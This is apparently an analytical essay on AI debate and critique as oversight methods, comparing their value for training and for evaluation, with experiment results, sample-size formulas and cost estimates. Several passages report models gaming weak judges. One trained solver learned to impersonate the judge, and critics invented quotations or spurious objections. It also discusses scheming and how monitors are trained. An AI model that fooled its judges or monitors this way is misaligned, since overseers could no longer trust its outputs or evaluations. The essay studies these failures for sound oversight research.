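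The 2026 experiments by Brown-Cohen and Kenton are better evidence for training, because they used much stronger models and measured the quality of the answers. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition mathematics problems. Bob, the same model in a different role, wrote a critique, with a limit of 50 to 150 words depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was *r*, the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. The judge stayed the same throughout, and on its own it solved only 66.7% of the validation problems.

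Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. She had learned to slip in remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the truth:

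(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain of two percentage points is modest, and it comes from comparing three runs without Bob to four with him. The statistical test also overstates how certain the gain is, because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. Brown-Cohen and Kenton put more weight on accuracy not falling after it peaked. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't know when to stop training.

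Bob found some real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording and wrote in capitals. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. Without a word limit, he won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a separate project in which answers improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

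This weakens Shah's suggestion that trained debaters could also serve as auditors. During training, Bob only has to pressure Alice enough to improve her answers, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that he may lie to do this. An evaluator who used the same Bob to check an answer key would run the same risk of false flags as with an assigned debate. In a further experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured. He improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly.

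It is also unclear how much training the critic needs. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each of 28 problems in coding, formal mathematics and visual reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. On the coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. If that holds more widely, evaluators can use a prompted critic instead of a trained one and lose very little.

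But selecting from a fixed pool can't teach a critic or a solver a trick that works across problems. Arcadia Alignment also could not rule out small gains from a stronger critic. Studies that updated the models suggest that training the critic helps. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic, and *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) found that critics that learned alongside the model improved factual writing and code more than fixed critics did.

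In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate, using Llama models of one to eight billion parameters to answer questions about long passages. The smallest model's estimates stayed at around 60% accuracy, its prover barely changed during training, and the larger models did little better. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium can exist even if ordinary training can't find it. Their result is a warning, but models this small could hardly break an argument into sensible parts, so it is weak evidence of what stronger models would learn.

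### What a good reward is for

In an exchange below Stein-Perlman's post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded to Shah's account by asking why anyone should want better rewards. Shlegeris accepts that bad rewards make a model more likely to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, but doubts that the effect is overwhelmingly strong. Shlegeris also doubts that a model will cause a catastrophe simply by exploiting a flawed reward, because developers would probably have seen earlier models exploit such flaws in less harmful ways. The most important reason to want better rewards, in Shlegeris's view, is that training on flawed ones makes a model less useful than it could have been.

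Shah thinks the effect on scheming could be large, but is very uncertain. Shah is less worried about models that merely exploit a flawed reward, and agrees that such exploitation wouldn't be a surprise, but doesn't expect scheming to be one either. Shah also sees a safety benefit in making models more useful. If better rewards let a smaller model do the work of a larger one, developers can use the smaller one, which Shah thinks is less likely to scheme.

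They also disagreed about whether debate training would produce better monitors, which are models that watch other models for dangerous actions. Shlegeris argued that it wouldn't help much, because developers have to make up the dangerous examples for a monitor's training and so already know the right labels. Shah replied that some of those made-up actions would turn out to be harmless, and debate could correct their labels. Developers could also train a general reasoner through debate and then prompt it to monitor, which might keep it from learning the quirks of artificial examples.

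If usefulness is the main benefit, measurement is a poor substitute for training, because finding a model's shortcomings doesn't fix them. But Shlegeris's reassurance about catastrophe depends on developers noticing earlier, milder failures. That requires measurement, which gets harder as models' work becomes harder to check.

### Finding a flawed reward and repairing it

Supporters of measurement can also cite the DeepMind experiment. The researchers could tell that Alice had started to fool the judge only because they had kept the correct answers. On a task without an answer key, developers could run debates over a sample of a model's outputs, notice when accuracy stopped rising with the reward, and go back to the best earlier version. A perfect check would have picked the version of Alice that scored 72.6%, only about two points below the result of debate training. The check would have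 to be good, because by then Alice had spent much of her training learning to persuade a judge.

The reply is that finding a flaw in the reward doesn't fix it. Developers who stop at 72.6% know that the reward has failed but have no better one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried two simpler fixes, showing the judge two solutions side by side and asking Alice to write in short numbered steps, and both did worse than leaving the reward unchanged. If developers respond to a bad audit by using debate verdicts as the new reward, they are using debate for training.

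Training with debate may also add more than two percentage points. When the researchers weakened the judge, Alice learned to fool it sooner when trained without an opponent, so stopping at the right time would probably preserve less progress. Debate was designed for tasks where the judge is much weaker than the model, and on those tasks, developers who use debate only for measurement may have to stop training almost as soon as they start.

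## The case that simpler checks do the same work

A third position is that a debate usually helps the judge no more than a simpler check would, although both arguments so far depend on it helping more. On this view, judges do improve after reading a debate, but most of the improvement comes from extra attempts at the question, a second opinion, or more computation. Someone checking an answer key could get any of these without a debate.

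### The alternatives and what they need

Suppose the answer key gives eight for the NMR question, and an evaluator wants to know whether to trust that answer. The table shows how much each check needs for that one entry, with a model as the judge.

| Check | Model calls | Human steps |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test program or proof checker | None | None per run, but someone has to write the tests or formal statement first |
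| One critique | 2 (critic, judge) | None, or one if a person judges |
| Three independent solutions | 3 | One if the solutions disagree with the key |
| Double consultancy | 3 (two advisers, judge) | None, or one if a person judges |
| Two-round debate | 5 (four speeches, judge) | None, or one if a person judges |
| Panel of three experts | None | Three reviews, plus a discussion if they disagree |

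The number of calls is only a rough guide to how much computation a check needs, because each later speaker has to read everything before it. In one of the coding experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critique and verdict used about 31,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, and a full debate used about 60,000.

To get independent solutions, the evaluator gives a model the question several times without showing it the key. If every solution gives four and the key doesn't, the key is suspect. But the solutions may share a mistake, because a model that tends to forget ring flips will usually forget them every time. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses a standard formula to measure the effect of shared errors, in which *n* votes whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) independent votes. If ρ is 0.5, nine votes are equivalent to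 1.8 independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that number above two. Expert panels have the same weakness.

In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, debate had a nine-point lead over a single consultant, and double consultancy made up most of it. Just averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies made up four of the nine points.

### Voting compared with discussion

Another line of research, also called debate, has no separate judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and vote. These experiments can't show whether a weak judge benefits from hearing arguments, but they test whether discussion is worth the computation it uses. They usually compare it with self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common one.

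In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tasks, averaged over 23 small models. Nine independent samples did at least as well as debate on every task, and 2.3 points better on commonsense questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate had only a slight average advantage over voting, and points out that several well-known earlier studies of debate did not control for computation.

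Nguyen, Gupta and Le explain why discussion can even do harm. If a model has a window of *W* tokens for reading and thinking together, the room left for thinking is

*g* = *W* − *q* − *c* − (*n* − 1)*m*,

where *q* is the length of the question, *c* a fixed overhead, *n* the number of agents and *m* the length of each agent's message. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question, an overhead of 50 and messages of 300, a model working alone has 1,750 tokens to think with. In a group of five it has 550. Across 980 combinations of task, model, window and group size, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93%, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The difference nearly disappeared when the window was large, so these results say more about the cost of reading than about the quality of the arguments. A judge reading one critique pays much less of that cost.

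Voting always discards a correct answer that only a minority gives. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that debate beats voting when it recovers more of these answers than it overturns correct majorities. If a correct minority exists on 10% of questions and debate recovers half of them, accuracy rises by five points. If the majority is right on 80% of questions and debate overturns 5% of those, accuracy falls by four. With a matched compute budget, four debating agents based on Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples. This advantage is fragile, because 2.5 of the 3.2 points came from a single set of 60 questions about morality.

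### Critique models

OpenAI researchers studied single critiques well before the recent debate experiments. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries and showed eight of its critiques at a time to people looking for flaws. They found about 50% more flaws than people without help. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers, and readers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers who planted these flaws also judged which objections were valid. They accepted 71% of those from assisted readers and 73% of those from unassisted readers, so the critiques hadn't simply made people fussier.

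Saunders and colleagues also found early on that critiques helped the model improve its own summaries, but that using computation to generate several revisions without a critique and keeping the best one seemed to work better.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that looks for mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and CriticGPT caught more of them than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers then ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, second raters who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

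This label verification used one critique and one human step, and it worked. The improvement came partly from the critic choosing which answers people should recheck and partly from it telling them what to look for. However, three-quarters of its reports led to no substantial correction, so accepting them automatically would have damaged the data. McAleese and colleagues thought one critique might be much weaker than a longer procedure such as debate.

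### An experiment in which the arguments added nothing

*Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) tested debate on programming tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both were right or both wrong. The experiment varied the task, the model family, the number of proposed solutions (one or two), and whether debaters used their first attempt at a speech or the best of four. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than the matching form of consultancy in 11 of the 16 conditions, equally accurate verdicts in four, and more accurate verdicts in one.

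In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw only the proposed solutions as when it also saw speeches. Any gain over working alone came from seeing a stronger model's answers. The worst result was on programming tasks with two solutions by GPT-5-mini. The judge accepted wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% with the solutions alone. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were accurate in 11% of debates and 62% of consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

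Debate won only on the ARC-AGI puzzles, with a single solution from GPT-5-mini. Choosing the best of four speeches raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% with debate, but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% with consultancy. Better arguments may therefore make a difference on hard problems.

Elasky and Nakasako later blamed the 90% figure on faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming benchmark. A critic can truthfully say that a program will fail a test when the test is wrong. That is a reasonable explanation for the programming results, but debate also mostly trailed on the puzzles, which have no such tests. The models may have been too weak.

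### An experiment in which one critique was enough

Three months later the same two researchers, now with Goyal, used stronger models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer solved 976 competitive programming problems or 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzle set, and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was right. The judge saw one of the following:

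- the solution alone
- the solution and the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy)
- the solution and a critic's opening message
- the solution and a full debate, with two rounds of speeches from both sides

The critic was free to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognises correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that always says "correct" therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

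| Debater and judge | Task | Opening critique, compared with solution alone | Full debate, compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | +2.3 | −0.2 |

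The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the critic's first message accounted for essentially all of the benefit. The large Qwen pair's judge scored 66.1 with the solution alone, 69.2 with the proposer's defence, 84.6 with the critic's first message and 83.3 with the full debate. In all three pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems.

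This result is about verdicts from models that nobody was training, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether later speeches would help in training. But the DeepMind experiment that gives the best evidence for debate training also had the critic write only one critique.

### The critic has to know something the judge doesn't

One programming problem shows how a critique helps. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that this was impossible. The proposer's program treated *n* as the smallest possible *s*, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. The judge first reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and found that the program accepted this impossible case.

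In the gpt-oss pair, a critic found an equally good counterexample. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and it still accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Models in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone doesn't explain why critiques helped in only three. The difference was whether the critic's verdicts were more accurate than those the judge reached from the solution alone. In the two pairs where critiques didn't help, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. These two judges also checked less when they had a critique to read. The gpt-oss judge did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in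 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to separate these two explanations from each other or from the models' general ability.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* therefore recommends comparing the critic with the judge on a small labelled sample before using debate, and then reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. An evaluator with a doubtful answer key would first have to pay experts to label the sample.

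The same data suggest that asking the critic for its own verdict is an even simpler check. The large Qwen critic's verdicts were wrong on 10.7% of problems, and the judge was wrong on 11.3% after reading its opening critique, so the judge did not improve on the critic's accuracy. When the researchers instead used the 122B model as the judge, the score for judging without a critique rose from 66.1 to 80.1. That is three-quarters of the gain from the critique, although adding a critique to the stronger judge still gave another 4.6 points. An evaluator who trusts the strongest available model can get most of the benefit by asking it directly, but debate is mainly meant for evaluators who don't trust it.

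### Replies from the other side

Supporters of debate can reply that a lone critic may object to everything. CriticGPT's longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. Even the critics that were free to agree sometimes made up faults. The large Qwen critic did so for about 5% of correct solutions, and the smaller one for about one in six. At the 5% rate, a critic checking an answer key with 950 right entries and 50 wrong ones would raise about 45 false flags, nearly as many as the 50 real errors.

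A rebuttal can expose a mistaken objection. On one puzzle, a critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's correct grid as a 7 and declared the solution wrong. The proposer replied by quoting the row. Without this rebuttal, a judge would have had to notice the misreading unaided.

Rebuttals made little difference to wrongful rejections in the stronger pairs. With the large Qwen models, the judge wrongly rejected a correct solution on 3.4% of problems with or without rebuttals. With the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals reduced wrongful rejections from 11.4% of problems to 7.5%, but increased wrongful acceptances from 11.1% to 14.9%. Elasky and colleagues count this as no gain, which is fair when a third of the solutions are wrong. In an answer key where nearly every entry is right, the drop in wrongful rejections would outweigh the rise in wrongful acceptances. A rebuttal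 may therefore be worth using when the judge is weak and few of the answers being checked are wrong.

Programs and proof checkers avoid most of these problems, but they cover few subjects outside mathematics and software. Before a program could settle the NMR question, someone would have to encode the relevant chemistry, including the ring flip. Tests can also be wrong. The instructions for one task in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, called for a series as long as the number of days in a date range, with both end dates counted. That suggests ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten. The judge accepted the programs but they failed the test, and the debate led the researchers to the test's fault.

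### What an equal-compute comparison has to hold fixed

Elasky and colleagues did try to rule out extra computation as the explanation for their programming results. They had two proposers each write and defend a solution, and compared this with a single proposer. The score rose by 2.1 points for the large Qwen pair, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 for the smaller pair. More advocacy is evidently no substitute for a critic. But neither proposer argued against the other's answer, so this was not double consultancy in the usual sense, and it doesn't rule out cheaper rivals such as repeated votes. A fair comparison would hold the following fixed:

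- **The answers under review.** Every method should check the same solutions or key entries.
- **Total tokens.** These should include hidden reasoning and everything the models read, since counting only speeches makes long debates look too cheap.
- **The available models.** If a strong model may write critiques, the rival methods should be able to use it as the judge or have it solve the question several times.
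- **Work on the prompts.** Removing instructions that told the Qwen3.5-35B judge to be sceptical raised its score on solutions alone by 8.5 points and barely changed its score with a critique. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.
- **Human time.** This includes the time people spend dismissing false flags.
- **The false-flag rate.** A method that finds more errors may only be objecting more often.

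In the programming experiment, one full debate used about as many tokens as two separate critiques with a verdict on each. Two critiques are therefore the obvious baseline for a debate with rebuttals to outperform.

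## What evaluation and training each cost

If a debate costs a few dollars, running 400 for measurement is cheap, but running five million for training is very expensive. That difference is a major reason to use debate for measurement instead. But if the judge makes mistakes, more verdicts are needed to reach the same precision, and someone has to pay experts to find out how often the judge is wrong.

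### How many verdicts each use needs

To estimate what share of a model's answers are right, an evaluator can judge a random sample of

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

answers, where *p* is the true share, *e* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. The evaluator doesn't know *p* in advance, but *p* = 0.5 gives the largest sample, so it is the safe choice. A margin of five percentage points then takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 answers. A margin of one point takes about 9,600, because a margin five times smaller needs 25 times the sample.

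Training uses far more graded answers than evaluation does. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason purely by reinforcement learning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The total was 5.3 million graded answers, about 14,000 times as many as the smaller evaluation needs and 550 times as many as the larger one. Simple programs graded the answers by comparing final answers with a key or running code against tests, so grading added almost no expense, which would not have been true if each verdict had required a debate.

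Later training runs are on a similar scale. NVIDIA used a batch size of 8,192 for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), so one batch needs almost as many verdicts as an evaluation accurate to within a percentage point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total for an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super, at 1.2 million attempts.

The gap is narrower when evaluators are looking for rare failures. They must check about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of sound answers, it will raise about 300 false alarms in a sample that contains about three real failures, and someone has to separate the two.

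### What the judge's mistakes add

The sample sizes above assume a judge that is never wrong. For a real judge, let sensitivity be the share of right answers it accepts and specificity the share of wrong answers it rejects. If an evaluator knows both, then

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the earlier example, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 and accepted 62% of answers, from which this formula gives the true accuracy of 60%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to correct for unreliable medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

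The denominator, usually written *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by *J* removes the judge's bias but magnifies the chance variation in the observed rate. The number of items needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/*J*²:

*n* = *z*²*r*(1 − *r*) / (*e*²*J*²),

where *r* is the observed rate.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong ones. If the judge is 74% accurate, *J* is 0.74 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, and the evaluation needs 1,668 items for a margin of five points. If the judge is 84% accurate, *J* is 0.68 and the evaluation needs 831 items, about half as many. Michael and colleagues reported that human judges were 74% accurate after consultancy and 84% accurate after debate.

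The smaller sample doesn't necessarily halve the total number of tokens used. In one of the coding experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a full debate used about twice as many tokens as a critique and a verdict. If debate brought a ten-point gain over a single critique there, the smaller sample would only just offset the longer transcripts. A smaller sample is more useful when a person is the judge, because that person has fewer cases to read.

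A judge's mistakes add more to the number of items needed when nearly all the answers are right. If a model is right 95% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within five percentage points takes 73 items with a perfect judge and 520 with a judge that is 84% accurate. That is seven times as many, because most of the answers the less accurate judge rejects are right ones it has misjudged. If the model were right half the time, that judge would need only about twice as many items as a perfect one. Both good models and well-made answer keys have a high share of right answers, so checking either one with an imperfect judge takes many more items.

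### Finding out how often the judge is wrong

Evaluators can't learn a judge's error rates from its verdicts alone. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for judges that compare two answers at a time. A judge biased towards elaborate answers gives the same verdicts as an unbiased judge would if the elaborate answers really were better. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did nothing to separate the two explanations. GPT-4o-mini showed this bias, choosing the more elaborate answer every time when the content was equally good. Xu and colleagues suggest checking the judge against a few trusted labels, or showing it the same content in both a terse and an elaborate version.

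Uncorrected scores can also put models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that marks other models against its own answers to two-option questions. If the other models get right everything the judge does, plus some questions it gets wrong, the judge ranks them in reverse order of accuracy, because it marks each additional right answer as wrong.

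So an evaluator needs experts to label some answers, and can use those labels in two ways. One is to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a separate calibration set and put them into the formula above. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the resulting estimate as

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *a*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²,

where *a* is the true rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The calibration set contains *m*₁ right answers and *m*₀ wrong ones. Judging more answers shrinks the first term but leaves the other two alone, so at some point only more expert labels will help.

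The alternative is prediction-powered inference, in which experts grade a random sample of the very answers under evaluation and the judge's verdicts adjust for the luck of the draw:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample).

If the judge accepts a larger share of answers in the sample than overall, the model probably did unusually well on the sampled questions, so the evaluator lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts' grades. If the judge is useless, λ is zero and the evaluator relies on the experts' grades alone.

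The table gives the numbers for a margin of error of five percentage points, when half the answers are right and the judge is as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. The last two columns assume that the judge can give as many verdicts as needed. Without a judge, experts would have to grade 385 answers.

| Judge's accuracy | Judge's verdicts, if its error rates are known | Expert labels with a separate calibration set | Expert labels with prediction-powered inference |
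|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9,604 | 9,220 | 369 |
| 74% | 1,668 | 1,284 | 296 |
| 84% | 831 | 447 | 207 |
| 94% | 497 | 112 | 87 |

Separately calibrating a judge with 84% accuracy thus takes more expert labels than evaluating without the judge. Lee and colleagues show that, with symmetric errors, calibration saves expert labels overall on a single model only if the judge's accuracy is above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

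A separate calibration set would still be worth labelling if evaluators could reuse it for one model after another, but that works only when the judge makes the same mistakes whichever model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. Its *J* was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is indistinguishable from guessing. In one comparison, using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct the other model's score produced a confident result in favour of the worse model. The differences were much smaller on mathematics questions. But evaluators have to label answers from each model to find out whether the judge's error rates carry over, and this takes much of the work that reusing the set was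 meant to avoid.

This finding is awkward for debate, because a new model that writes some of the arguments may also argue better than the last one. Evaluators should expect to recalibrate for each model.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Prediction-powered inference never needs more expert labels than grading by hand, but how many it saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, it needs 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as grading by hand. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using the same data can do better. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so even unlimited verdicts can't save more than half of the expert labels.

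High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge will save many labels. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that calls every answer correct agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its verdicts are worthless. A judge that is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers does better, but it still saves only 39% of the labels.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- Answers are either right or wrong, and the judge gives a yes or a no. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.
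- The experts label a uniformly random sample.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, and the method treats the judge as a black box.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right.

The largest possible saving stayed below half in almost every case on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions. It went above half when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

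Allowing an estimate to be slightly biased doesn't reduce its error much. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in return for a steadier estimate by restricting the judge's error rates to a range that the labelled data make plausible. They report mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than comparable methods, or 30% lower when they also group answers by the judge's confidence.

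Dropping uniform sampling can save more labels, at least when the aim is to compare two models. If both models give the same answer to a question, that question can't affect the difference between their scores, whatever the right answer is. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) therefore has experts label only the questions on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on a tenth of the questions, the evaluator needs about a tenth of the labels. A judge can help choose which disagreements to label first, and a bad judge wastes money but doesn't invalidate the result.

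Debate could make the judge accurate enough that the last assumption no longer holds. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, so that experts working without a judge would have to grade 323 answers. With an unaided judge that is 65% accurate, they would have to grade 298. If debate raises the judge's accuracy to 85%, the judge is more accurate than the model and the theorem no longer applies, but the experts still have to grade 179 answers, more than half of the original 323. At 95%, they would have to grade only 71.

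So the judge has to be much more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, using it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A tenfold reduction therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, the judge must be right at least 99% of the time.

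Elasky and colleagues' results let us calculate how much one real critique helped. In their smaller Qwen pair, about a third of the solutions were wrong, and the judge misjudged 22.5% of them after reading the critic's opening message. Under the general limit, the critique could make each label as useful as about three labels without it. Given the judge's actual mix of mistakes, each label would be only as useful as about 1.3, and adding the rebuttals wouldn't improve on that.

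A large saving is most likely on tasks where finding a mistake is much easier than avoiding one. Marro and colleagues have some evidence of this gap in mathematics. Treating GPT-5.4's judgments as correct, they found that all eight of their models were reliable critics, with agreement rates of 88% to 96%, although the models' share of right answers ranged from 16% to 99%. A critic that is right 90% of the time helps a lot in grading the weakest of those models but little in grading the strongest, which makes fewer mistakes than its critics do.

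### The price of one evaluation

GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting researchers' salaries. The people who wrote and checked the questions earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough breakdown of the budget allows half an hour for writing each question, 15 minutes for each of two experts in the subject to answer it, and 20 minutes for each of three people from outside the subject. That comes to two hours and $200 per question, and the benchmark still contains some mistakes. The people from outside the subject spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because they got large bonuses for right answers.

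Marro and colleagues spent about $3,300 on model fees, including those for preliminary experiments. Their study also took 90 hours of human work and covered 352 questions and 2,464 answers. They don't say what the human adjudicators' time cost, but all the adjudicators had a master's degree or a doctorate, and at GPQA's rate their time would cost $9,000. That would bring the total to $12,300, or about $5 per answer. Human work would account for nearly three-quarters of the total, even though it averaged only 2.2 minutes per answer. Halving the number of cases that reach a person would save more than eliminating the model fees.

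Once GPQA has an answer key, a program can score any number of models against it for almost nothing. Marro and colleagues' method has no key, so each new model's answers need new critiques and sometimes new human rulings. At $200 per question for the key and $5 per answer without one, the key becomes cheaper after about 40 models. It loses that advantage if the questions are too hard for experts to write a key, or if models become too capable for the test to be useful within a year.

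Using a protocol to check an existing answer key adds very little to the cost of a benchmark. Marro and colleagues paid $1.34 per answer in model fees. At that rate, running every GPQA question through a similar process would cost about $800, less than 1% of what the benchmark cost to make. Repairing a key requires a verdict on every entry, so sampling can't reduce the cost, but this hardly matters for a benchmark of this size. The expensive part is paying experts to rule on the entries that the process flags.

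The next table applies these prices to both uses. The last row uses a figure from *JudgeLM* (2023), whose researchers paid about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments.

| How each verdict is reached | Price of one | 385 answers | 9,600 answers | 5.3 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert spends 15 minutes | $25 | $9,600 | $240,000 | $133 million |
| Models critique and judge, and people rule on contested cases | $5 | $1,900 | $48,000 | $27 million |
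| The same, without the people | $1.34 | $520 | $13,000 | $7.1 million |
| One AI judgment at 2023 prices | $0.04 | $15 | $380 | $210,000 |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The fees paid by Marro and colleagues also covered writing the questions and answers, and judges now write much longer reasoning than GPT-4 did in 2023. An evaluator with a fallible judge needs more than 385 verdicts. An evaluation is still affordable in every row, while a training run is far too expensive in the first row but possible in the last.

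### Whether training really is too expensive

Training would cost too much if people had to judge every answer, but developers stopped working that way some time ago. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a 235-billion-parameter model to act as the judge. Given a conversation and two possible replies, the model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each reply before scoring them. This is a good part of what a debate judge does, and NVIDIA built the model to do it throughout a reinforcement-learning run.

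Judging can also use a small share of the hardware. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training a Nemotron model to write proofs for olympiad problems, with 2,048 attempts in each batch. The run used 128 computing nodes to update the model, 128 to generate proofs and 16 for the judge, so judging used about 6% of the total. If a debate replaced that judge and needed ten times as much computation, it would take 160 nodes and increase the run's total hardware by about half. Developers would pay that considerable expense for a clearly better model.

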